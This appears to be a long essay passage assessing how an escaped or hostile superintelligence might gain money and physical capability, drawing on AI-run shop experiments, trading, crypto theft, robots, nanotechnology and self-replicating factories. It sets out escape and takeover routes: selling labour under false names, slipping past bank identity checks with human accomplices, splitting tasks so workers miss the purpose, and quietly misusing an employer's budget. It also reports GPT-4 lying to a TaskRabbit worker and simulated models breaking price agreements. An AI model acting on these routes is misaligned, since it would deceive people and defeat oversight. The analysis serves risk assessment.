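Johnson's shop, Andon Market, grew out of a series of experiments by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses. In the first experiment, in 2025, Andon and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, the agent announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days.

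Newer models with better tools did much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase, with machines in San Francisco, New York and London, largely eliminated loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was making the agent look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. The second agent cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents also nearly signed an onion futures contract, which American law bans. People stocked the shelves, and they checked every purchase because the shopkeeping agent could not make payments.

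Andon Market is a harder test because it has rent and wages to cover. Andon's founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave an agent called Luna a debit card and instructions to make a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. After five months, just over $60,000 was left. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts sales at about $20,000 and the cost of running the AI at about the same.

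The true loss is probably larger. Over five months, rent comes to $37,500, and one worker at $22 an hour for 40 hours a week would cost about $19,000. Adding the AI bill brings the total to about $77,000, not counting the stock Luna bought. But if the account started with $100,000, took in $20,000 and still held $60,000, it had paid out only about $60,000, so Andon was presumably covering some costs itself. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* gives a different figure, a loss of $62,000 after four months.

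Many of the agents' mistakes were failures of memory and common sense. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent running Andon's café there ordered 120 eggs, though the café has no stove. Better models may stop making such mistakes. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon, says people probably can't run a vending machine much better than AI can, and guesses that AI will be able to run something like Walmart in two years. Petersson has since begun offering other companies Pion, the system that runs his shops. According to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a person sets the strategy and a lead agent hands out the work, but the projects were still losing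 money in September.

Andon also tests models in a simulation where they run a vending machine for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may cheat or deliver late, and a model's score is its year-end balance, averaged over five runs. Andon estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, averaged about $8,000.

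In a competitive version, three newer models ran rival vending machines and could email each other. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon sold below it, which is a little evidence that AIs won't always keep their agreements with each other.

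These results may understate what a hostile system of similar ability could earn. Anthropic suspects that the shopkeeper made many of its bad deals because it was trained to be helpful, and etailment reports that Petersson said more ruthless models made more money in tests.

### Revenue from selling AI labour

AI companies already earn far more than any of these shops. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, report that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though it also made enormous losses. But customers paid OpenAI, not its models, and a model can't spend any of the money its work brings in unless someone gives it a way to pay.

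Revenue labelled "agentic" may not come from an agent's success in business. According to MarketBeat's *What Amber International (AMBR) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, the financial technology firm told investors that income from one of its agent products came mainly from charges for using its platform, rather than payments for an agent's results. Such revenue is good evidence that people will pay for AI labour, but not that an agent could run a profitable business alone.

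But an escaped system could sell its labour under a false name. On Epoch's figures for debugging, it could charge $50 for an hour's work that cost it at most $10. If it sold 100,000 such hours a day at a profit of $40 each, it would make $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. However, it would need enough customers willing to keep paying human prices when they could rent a similar AI for $10. Competition would push the price down towards the cost of computing.

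A superintelligence could earn more by selling something nobody else could make, such as a much better chip design. A buyer would probably want to know who designed it, and might need a year or more to turn it into chips.

A superintelligence could also gain a little on every ordinary deal. In April 2026, Anthropic had versions of Claude buy and sell real goods on behalf of 69 employees. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that they made 186 deals worth about $4,000 in total. Some versions clearly did better than others, but the people they represented couldn't tell. The average deal was worth only about $21, though, and people might check the price of a house more carefully.

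An AI that already works for a rich company may not need to earn money. If it can approve purchases, it can misuse the company's budget as long as the auditors don't notice.

### Why trading profits shrink

Trading seems a natural way for a superintelligence to get rich, since it needs no staff or premises and rewards good predictions immediately. Language models have had mixed results. In Alpha Arena, a contest that the company Nof1 held in October and November 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money. After about two and a half weeks, Qwen3 Max had gained 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 had gained 5%. The other four had lost money, with losses of 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 45% for Grok 4, 57% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63% for GPT-5. Together, the six had lost about 28%. These models are now old, and luck matters a lot when trading with borrowed money for such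 a short time.

The developer whose AI forecasters traded on a prediction market did far better, multiplying his $35 about 55,000-fold in seven months. Another seven months at that rate would have given him about $107 billion, but large sums can't grow that fast on a prediction market because there isn't nearly enough money on the other side of the bets.

The best-documented example is the Medallion fund, which the American firm Renaissance Technologies runs with mathematical models. Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) gives its average return from 1988 to 2018 as 66% a year before fees. At that rate, $1 million would become $10 billion in about 18 years and, if the fund could keep growing, $1.6 trillion ten years later. But Renaissance has kept the fund to around $10 billion, and pays out profits rather than reinvesting them all. A fund of that size making 66% a year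 earns $6.6 billion a year, or $66 billion over ten years.

Renaissance limits the fund because large orders move prices. Someone who buys a lot of a share pushes its price up while still buying. As a rough empirical rule, the average cost of this, as a fraction of the order's value, is

cost ≈ σ × √(*Q*/*V*)

where σ is the share's typical daily price movement, *Q* is the size of the order and *V* is the value of all trading in the share that day. If the trader's prediction is worth a fraction α of each dollar invested, the profit is

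profit = *Q* × (α − σ√(*Q*/*V*))

Suppose a trader correctly expects a 0.5% rise in a share that typically moves 2% a day and has $1 billion of daily trading.

| Order | Cost of moving the price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.20% | $30,000 |
| $28 million | 0.33% | $46,000 |
| $40 million | 0.40% | $40,000 |
| $62.5 million | 0.50% | $0 |
| $100 million | 0.63% | −$132,000 |

The trader does best with an order of about $28 million, and loses money above $62.5 million despite being right about the share.

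The same formula partly supports people who expect a superintelligence to get rich. The largest possible profit is 4α³*V*/(27σ²), so doubling the expected price change multiplies the profit by eight. A trader who correctly expected a 1% rise could make about $370,000 on this share instead of $46,000. The profit can't keep growing this way, because with an expected rise of 5% the most profitable order would be almost three times the day's total trading. But a superintelligence could also trade thousands of shares, currencies and bonds, and look for slower price changes that leave more time to buy.

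Medallion's limit applies to Medallion's methods, and a better trader might have a much higher one. The hedge fund firm Citadel began 2022 with tens of billions of dollars and made about $16 billion for its investors that year, then the largest annual gain by any hedge fund. An AI that started with a few thousand dollars might multiply its money very quickly, but its growth would slow as its orders got larger, and its brokers would start to ask who it was.

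### What crime has yielded

Theft can be much faster. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in a single attack, which the FBI attributed to North Korea. That is enough to pay 10,000 people $75,000 a year for two years. The thieves were human, so getting more than a billion dollars in a day doesn't require superintelligence. If AIs surpass people at hacking, as even Barak and Edelman expect, an AI could probably steal at least as much.

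It is less clear whether a superintelligence could steal a hundred times as much. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $3.4 billion in thefts across the industry that year, so the Bybit theft alone was over two-fifths of the total. A series of thefts on that scale would lead exchanges to stop withdrawals, and the stolen currency would lose value as people lost confidence in it.

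Thieves must also turn what they steal into something they can use. Two months after the attack, Bybit's chief executive said that investigators could still trace about 69% of the money and had lost track of 28%, while exchanges and others had frozen only 4%. That is poor protection, but the North Korean thieves had a government to shelter them. An escaped AI would need to find people willing to handle the money and trust them not to keep it.

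### AIs that hire people

OpenAI's GPT-4 system card (2023) describes the best-known early case of an AI getting a paid worker to help it. The group that later became METR tested whether GPT-4 could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

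In the TaskRabbit episode, a researcher carried out GPT-4's instructions because it couldn't use a web browser. The researcher had also suggested using TaskRabbit. In the same tests, GPT-4 was ineffective at acquiring resources by itself.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, is designed for AI agents to hire people for errands and other physical tasks. It quickly attracted many people looking for work, but far fewer jobs. *Wired* reporter Reece Rogers offered his services there that month but earned nothing, and found that the jobs were mostly publicity for AI companies.

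Luna's hiring is better evidence because the jobs were real and lasted months. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna advertised on the jobs site Indeed and held about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes with its camera off. When one applicant mentioned the camera, Luna explained that it was an AI and had no face. Luna rejected physics and computer science students because they had never worked in a shop.

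Luna has been much worse at getting people to do the work. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote itself. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon's staff prompted it to look for the policy, and the staff then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna has also approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that he sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor (quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

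A superintelligence would depend on reports, photographs and deliveries to know whether a distant worker had done the job. Human employers have the same problem, and manage it with supervisors, contracts and the threat of legal action. An AI in hiding could also hire supervisors, but it couldn't easily take legal action.

### Identity checks and banks

Andon Labs legally employs Luna's workers and guarantees their wages, so they aren't relying on an AI to pay them. Its founders signed the lease and opened the bank account. When a worker who had forgotten her credit card asked for a small advance, Luna offered to send it through the payment app Venmo but had no account.

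An AI can't legally own money or sign a contract in its own right, so it needs a person or company to do so. American banks must generally identify the people who own or control a company before opening its account, and must report suspicious transactions. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up an American company, use its operating agreement to put software in charge, and then leave it with no human members. Even if courts accepted this, a bank could refuse to serve the company.

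Some firms, including United Airlines and eBay, are also trying to block agents, according to Rike and Buchanan. This may mostly stop agents that don't disguise themselves as human customers.

Criminals regularly get around identity checks with help from ordinary people. In July 2025, an American court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers pose as Americans. The workers used stolen identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 companies, and the scheme brought in over $17 million in about three years. An AI that could imitate a remote worker might get jobs the same way, with a similar helper.

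Legal rules limit how fast an AI can secretly earn and spend money, but they don't make it impossible. A few thousand dollars in wages may attract no attention, but a new company that receives a billion dollars will attract a lot. The AI could spread the money over many accounts, but each would need another name and perhaps another accomplice, who might talk. It could avoid banks by using cryptocurrency, but most sellers of factories and laboratory equipment don't accept it.

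### Would workers notice what they were building?

An AI could split a task among workers so that each small piece looks harmless on its own. People have apparently done terrible things without understanding them. In 2017, two women poisoned Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. They said they thought it was a prank for a television show, and that the organisers had paid them for similar pranks before. Malaysian prosecutors dropped the murder charges against both women, though one pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

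Organizers of large projects can keep their purpose secret too. Most of the people who worked on the first atomic bomb in the 1940s didn't know what they were helping to make. But they knew they were working for their own government in wartime, and had good reason not to ask. Strangers who received odd instructions from an unknown company would have less reason to trust it.

Dividing the work also has a cost, because secrets are harder to keep among more people, just as they are among more copies of an AI. If ten workers each have an independent 5% chance of realising what is happening and reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 40%. Suppose the AI divides the same work among 100 people. If each now has a 0.3% chance of working it out, the total falls to 26%, but if each has a 0.6% chance, it rises to 45%. Roughly speaking, dividing a job among ten times as many people reduces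 the risk only if it makes each of them more than ten times less likely to report it. (The figures are invented, and workers who talk to each other would be more likely to find out.)

How well this works depends on the project. A data centre looks the same whoever is going to use it, so its builders could know everything about the work and still suspect nothing. A weapon is harder to disguise, since some of the materials are suspicious and their suppliers may check who is buying. Whoever puts the pieces together will also see more of the plan than anyone else, and an AI could avoid this risk only with a robot good enough to do the job.

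## Acting in the physical world

A program without a body can act on the physical world by getting people to do the work, sending orders to laboratories and factories, taking over installed machines, or operating robots. These laboratories, factories, machines and robots already exist, and people own, staff or repair nearly all of them.

### Human hands

A paid worker may still lack the skill to do the job. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial, is the best evidence on whether AI can guide unskilled people through difficult physical work. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. One group could consult AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

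Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with AI doing anything from lowering the completion rate by nine percentage points to raising it by six. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five separate tasks, but those differences could also be due to chance.

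Much of laboratory work depends on manual skill and careful observation, and the models had only the information the novices gave them. A system with a camera feed might have caught more mistakes, and an AI with money could hire trained technicians instead of beginners. The trial is therefore good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 couldn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do with a professional.

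Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects much more from AI-directed labour. It estimates that AI could make individual workers twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers could double. Together, these would increase physical output twelvefold, which the paper rounds to about tenfold. The trial gives some reason to doubt that individual productivity would double in delicate work, but it provides little evidence about warehouses or building sites, where the instructions are easier to follow.

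### Laboratories and factories for hire

Some laboratories need little human labor. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory. People still prepared the chemicals, but machines ran more than 36,000 reactions. After six rounds of experiments, the cost of making a test protein had fallen by 40%.

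The AI could try about 6,000 recipes in a round, far more than a person could set up by hand, but it had to wait for each round to finish before using the results to design the next. The equipment was also built for experiments with small volumes of liquid, so it couldn't test something like a jet engine.

Anyone can send a design file to a manufacturer and get circuit boards or metal parts within days or weeks. Advanced chips take months to make, even after the design is finished. In each case, the manufacturer knows what it made and where it sent it.

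### Machines already in place

Software can also act through machines that people have connected to it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which came to light in 2010, damaged roughly a thousand uranium centrifuges at an Iranian plant by changing how fast they spun. Its human creators needed detailed knowledge of that plant.

In February 2026 Waymo said its driverless cars were giving more than 400,000 rides a week. An AI that controlled such a fleet could move people and parcels around a city, but it couldn't use the cars to build anything. Most machines likewise do only the job they were designed for, so an intruder can break them, or make them break something else, much more easily than it can get them to make something new.

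Waymo's cars also rely on city infrastructure. When a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many of the cars stopped in the road, and the company suspended its service.

### Robots

Robots could in principle do any of this work. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most were arms that repeat a programmed motion. Robots meant for varied work are far rarer. The research firm Omdia estimates that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

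Humanoid robots are already fairly cheap. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, puts the price of a child-sized one from the Chinese company Unitree at about $13,500, and says Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it could do the job of a worker paid $30 an hour.

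The evidence on reliability is mixed. The robot maker Figure says its humanoids loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory, with a target of placing over 99% correctly. At that pace, a robot with 99% accuracy would misplace a part about every 80 minutes. Figure also found that the forearm broke down most often. Robots do much worse at less repetitive work. The winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, a contest in simulated housework, earned only 26% of the available credit.

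Binder thinks robot hardware is good enough but robots lack adequate control. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through machines. Amputees farm and weld with a simple split hook that has no sense of touch. If a person can do skilled work with such crude equipment, an AI with a person's ability to see, plan and correct itself should be able to as well. An AI that could do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, would already have much of that ability.

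This is a strong argument about what robots could do, but a weaker one about how long they would keep doing it. Until robots can reliably replace the forearm themselves, a robot workforce depends on human mechanics.

### The shopping trip

An AI that had all this equipment and could think a thousand times faster than a person still wouldn't finish its projects a thousand times sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why with a three-hour shopping trip in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page that accompanies their book. The shopper spends two hours riding a horse to the shop and back, and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 0.2 hours, so the whole trip takes 1.2 hours and is only 2.5 times faster. No car could make the trip more than three times faster, because choosing groceries would still take an hour.

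Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a job goes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

For the shopping trip, *p* is 2/3 and *s* is 10. In a research project where thinking takes 90% of the time and experiments take 10%, thinking a thousand times faster makes the project 9.9 times faster. If experiments take half the time, the project goes only twice as fast.

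Amodei made a similar point in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. An air force needs both pilots and planes, and another pilot doesn't help if it has run out of planes. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in each kind of work, meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. He lists the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics among the things that can keep those returns low.

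Amodei thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. That is only a tenfold acceleration, even though the AIs in his "country of geniuses" would think far faster than people. He evidently expects them to spend much of their time waiting for cells to grow and trials to finish.

### Getting round slow experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the hour in the shop isn't fixed either. If the shopper also found a way to choose groceries in 15 minutes, the trip would take 0.45 hours and the gain would rise to almost seven times. They think a fast mind would notice that it was mostly waiting for experiments and would work on that. If Anyone Builds It lists several ways it might do so:

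- It could find the answer in data that people have already collected.
- It could think of a quicker test that is just as reliable.
- It could run many quick, unreliable tests at once in place of a slow, reliable one.
- It could test many things in one messy experiment and work out the results by hard thinking.
- It could build equipment that runs experiments faster.
- It could build something that works whichever theory is true, and skip the test.

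Unreliable tests can give a reliable answer when many are combined. If a quick test is right 70% of the time, the majority verdict of 25 independent tests is right about 98% of the time. But this works only if the tests go wrong for different reasons. If all 25 tests use the same contaminated sample, they will probably agree on the wrong answer.

Engineers already do some of these things when failure is expensive. Designers can't launch a half-working space probe and fix it later, as programmers do with software, so they check everything in advance and include instruments that can run experiments nobody has thought of yet. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the first GPS satellites had two clock settings, one that corrected for relativity and one that didn't, so the satellites would work whether or not the theory was right.

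Their largest example is the Human Genome Project, which people expected to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and machines. The project is a fair example of people removing a bottleneck, though doing so took more than a decade. A superintelligence might design the better machines within hours, but somebody would still have to build them.

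Their example of Einstein is stronger than they make it. They say the world waited eight years for an eclipse to test general relativity, but Einstein published the finished theory in late 1915 and astronomers tested it in May 1919. The wait was eight years only if counted from 1911, when he published an earlier prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight, which was half the correct value. He corrected it by working on the theory, without any new measurement of starlight. But he also had precise records of Mercury's orbit from many years of observation.

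Thought can therefore replace many experiments where the laws are known or the data exist. It helps least where the process being studied takes a fixed time. To find out whether a treatment still works after ten years, an AI would have to wait ten years or find an earlier sign that it had good reason to trust.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that practice is another bottleneck. He thinks AIs get good at what they have practised, and that the records they would need don't exist for most tasks in the economy. Learning more efficiently from data doesn't help when the data doesn't exist. People have written a great deal about running companies, for instance, but he compares learning from this to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games.

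He also doubts that AIs could simulate the missing practice, partly because a market depends on the preferences of people the simulator has no information about. This argument is plausible for business and politics but weaker for physical work, because metal bends the same way in every factory. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that some AIs have learned to control robots purely in simulation.

### How much could it learn from a falling apple?

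Yudkowsky has made a far bolder claim about how little data a superintelligence would need. His story *That Alien Message* imagines a world full of Einsteins who notice stars flickering in a pattern. They receive about four million bits over six weeks, then have ten years to study them before the next batch. From a few such batches, they work out that they are looking at pictures of another universe and infer much of its physics. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis, by the third frame of a falling apple.

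titotal, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, disputes this. The writer, a computational physicist who uses a pseudonym, accepts that a few frames would reveal a lot. An AI could work out that objects exist in three dimensions and that they accelerate as they fall. But after that, each frame adds less, and the two-thousandth says almost nothing that the first twenty didn't.

The frames also lack the evidence that matters for gravity, which is the attraction between the apples. In Newton's theory, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. With nothing else acting on them, each would move little more than a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a distance about ten times smaller, but the correction doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. The camera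 shows two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract.

To measure the gravitational attraction between objects in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Telling Einstein's theory of gravity from Newton's is even harder, because their predictions for Mercury's orbit differ by only about a hundredth of a degree per century.

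In the discussion under *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, one reader suggested that quantum theory more or less requires weak gravity to look like Einstein's version, so a mind that had worked out quantum theory might get relativity with little extra work. titotal replied that Newton's law is much shorter to write and easier to compute, so anyone looking for the simplest explanation would choose it.

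The two sides are partly talking about different achievements. Yudkowsky claims that relativity would be on the AI's list of possible theories, and a sufficiently powerful mind might well list it. titotal claims that the AI couldn't pick it out from the others, which seems right. As Yudkowsky himself says, a bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, and it rules out none if it is unrelated to the question. The AI would have to know which theory was true to build anything that relied on relativity.

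As titotal acknowledges, a real superintelligence would have read all of published physics, so it would never face this puzzle. But it would face a similar one whenever it tried to build something whose details nobody had measured.

### The dispute over nanotechnology

The best-known case is molecular nanotechnology. The idea of building with molecular machinery comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who developed it in the 1980s and early 1990s. In one scenario that Yudkowsky has described for years, a superintelligence works out how proteins fold, orders some by email and gets someone to mix them. They form a primitive molecular machine that helps to build better ones, until the AI has tiny factories that can copy themselves. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* quotes a later version, in which Yudkowsky says the machines would build "diamondoid bacteria" that multiply using sunlight.

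An AI with such machines would not need robots or employees. It could also build its factories where nobody would see them, which is why these machines appear in so many stories of sudden takeover.

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, looked into how far anyone had got. Diamondoid usually means a family of very stiff, cage-shaped molecules of carbon and hydrogen. In the early 2000s, a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build with them by pressing molecules into place one at a time. It hoped to finish the first three of four stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

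The first task was to pick up a pair of carbon atoms with a tool, set it on a diamond surface and let go. Letting go was the hard part, because at that scale a tool holds an atom by bonding to it. In one set of simulations, the pair stayed attached to the tool four times out of five, and a version of the tool with silicon at its tip failed every time. In a later simulation, the better tool succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe. Two of the tools would also tend to stick together if they touched.

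Almost all of this work was done on computers. The one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty, gave up on diamond after ten months. Only one group had ever imaged the relevant surface clearly enough to see single atoms, so the team couldn't have told whether an attempt had worked. titotal guesses that nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current pace of research, if they are possible at all.

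Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of doubt in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* by pointing out that algae are already solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that copy themselves. Algae show that microscopic self-copying machines are possible, but they can't make arbitrary objects on command, and nobody knows whether something could do that and still grow as fast as algae. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, is highly uncertain whether anyone could make self-copying machines that consumed the Earth's resources. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that his proposal doesn't include a machine able to make any possible object.

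Living things also face shortages that would affect machines of the same size. *Grey goo is unlikely* notes that a lack of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, and a machine that needed rarer elements would spread even less easily outside a factory.

Some of titotal's readers objected that a superintelligence might not struggle with the things he had shown to be hard for human researchers. He answers that the equations governing molecules are too hard to solve exactly, so the AI would have to use approximations and check them by experiment. He adds that good simulations can take days or weeks even on supercomputers. A reader replied that days or weeks isn't long for an AI that nobody is watching. That is true of one simulation, but the time would add up if the project needed thousands in sequence.

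Readers also argued about how much the failure of one plan should matter. One compared Yudkowsky to a passenger who insists that the ship's boilers will explode and, when an engineer shows that they won't, says the ship will hit a sandbank instead. The passenger could still be right, but should be a little less sure. Another thought this comparison was unfair because the warning was about a saboteur, and the boilers were only an example. The first reader has the better case, because Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology as what he thought was a clear example of what a superintelligence could do. Evidence that it is very hard should therefore lower confidence somewhat, even if other methods remain.

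AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of most proteins well, which is one step of the scenario. People once cited the difficulty of this step as a reason to doubt the whole plan. But designing a factory out of proteins requires much more than knowing their shapes.

### Power and chips

Without nanotechnology, an AI would have to run on the same electricity and chips as everyone else. One of the four requirements in the RAND study was that the AI could keep running without human maintainers. Without them, the supplies of electricity and chips would fail at different speeds.

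Electricity would fail first. Power stations need fuel deliveries, repairs and people to balance supply against demand, and backup generators at data centres typically have fuel for a few days at most. Solar panels can last 25 years or more with little attention, so a small system with its own panels might keep running, but today's large data centres use far more power than rooftop panels could supply.

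Chips would last longer. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faulty processors or their memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. If each interruption had destroyed a chip, about 9% would have failed in a year, and at that rate about half would still be working after seven years. An AI could therefore go without new chips for some time, as long as it had spare cooling parts and a way to install them.

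Replacing the chips would be much harder. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on suppliers in many countries. An AI might settle for slower methods that people reject as too expensive, such as drawing circuits with a beam of electrons. It would still need very pure materials and clean factories.

A few robots building more from scrap would multiply only if each helped make more than one working replacement before it wore out. Copies made from salvaged parts would probably be clumsier than the originals, so a small group could dwindle. A thousand robots in a working factory would have a far better chance of multiplying.

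A hostile AI would therefore need to keep people working until machines could replace them, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. Many companies are trying to build those machines.

### Robots that build robots

An AI wouldn't need nanotechnology if ordinary robots could run the mines, power stations and factories needed to make more robots. Binder, a physicist at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has estimated how fast such an economy could grow. He assumes AI that can do any human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and no other new technology.

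He uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 tables cover 402 industries and show, for instance, how much electricity and ore aluminium smelting needs. He assumes that robots and chips replace the workers and that everything the economy makes goes back into growth. He calculates that physical output would then double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

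Binder argues that today's economy grows much more slowly because there is little point in building a factory without workers to staff it. If factories could make the workers, that limit would disappear. He adds that even if machines couldn't do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people, because workers freed from the other nineteen tasks could move to that one.

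The start would be slower because today's economy has few of the machine tools needed to make robots. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years and the second to take two. Robot production would grow from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

The estimate covers physical limits and leaves out wars, strikes and planning disputes. Binder thinks laws would delay the growth but not prevent it, because any country that allowed the robots would get rich. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with him commented that the work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, though a hostile AI would need only a possible route. The AI also wouldn't have to hide the robots if their owners thought the robots were working for them.

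### How fast solar power could double

In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder then asks how much faster growth could be with technology designed for speed. He starts with energy because, in his tables, the power supply is the part of an electrified economy that takes longest to reproduce. The key quantity is the energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce the energy used to make it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. If all its output went into making more panels, their number could double about every seven days at best.

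Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because they are built to survive outdoors for decades. Binder's panels would last one year. They are thin plastic films, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, with two light-absorbing layers inside. Robots would unroll them and staple them to the ground. Including batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would generate the energy used to build it in 10.4 days.

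The smelters and factories also take energy to build. In a fast-growing economy most of them are new, and have had little time to earn that energy back. If *g* is the growth rate per day, Binder's figures make the full payback time, in days,

*T* = 10.4 + 154*g*

The fastest possible growth rate is 1/*T*, which gives

154*g*² + 10.4*g* − 1 = 0

The solution is about 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. Allowing time to process materials and build the factories raises that to 16 days. The results for his four designs are:

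| Length of power lines | Batteries | Shortest doubling time | With building delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | No | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| 0 km | Yes | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km | No | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km | Yes | 13 days | 16 days |

Even with as many as twelve days of transport at each step of the supply chain, the doubling time is between about ten days and a month.

These figures assume that energy is the only limit, so any other shortage would slow growth. The design needs plenty of robot labour and a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. One chemical in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out when power output reached about five times the world's present use, though Binder thinks iodine could come from seawater and other designs could avoid caesium.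 He also says robots, vehicles and chips might take longer to multiply than the panels, because their supply chains are longer and more complicated.

Nanotechnology might not speed up this growth much. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, but they don't generate or transmit electricity. Binder argues that tiny machines would face much the same costs as his design if they had to store power overnight and move it long distances. If they did everything locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

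A one-megawatt solar field that doubled every 16 days could in principle reach 18 terawatts, roughly the world's present power use, in about 13 months. Each square metre would supply about 40 watts on average, so the panels would cover at least 450,000 square kilometres, the area of Sweden, and nobody could build that in secret. But an AI would need much less power just to keep itself running. A data centre that used one gigawatt would need about 25 square kilometres of solar film, less than some existing solar farms cover, and the field could reach that size in about 160 days if there were enough robots to lay it.

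## Rivals, defenders and early warnings

A 25-square-kilometre solar field with a data centre beside it would be an easy target, so a hostile AI with a workable plan could still be stopped. The comparison with chess is weakest here, because people facing a hostile AI could switch it off or bring in allies, including other AIs.

Whether they would succeed depends partly on whether they acted together. History has some discouraging examples of large societies that didn't.

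### Three small armies

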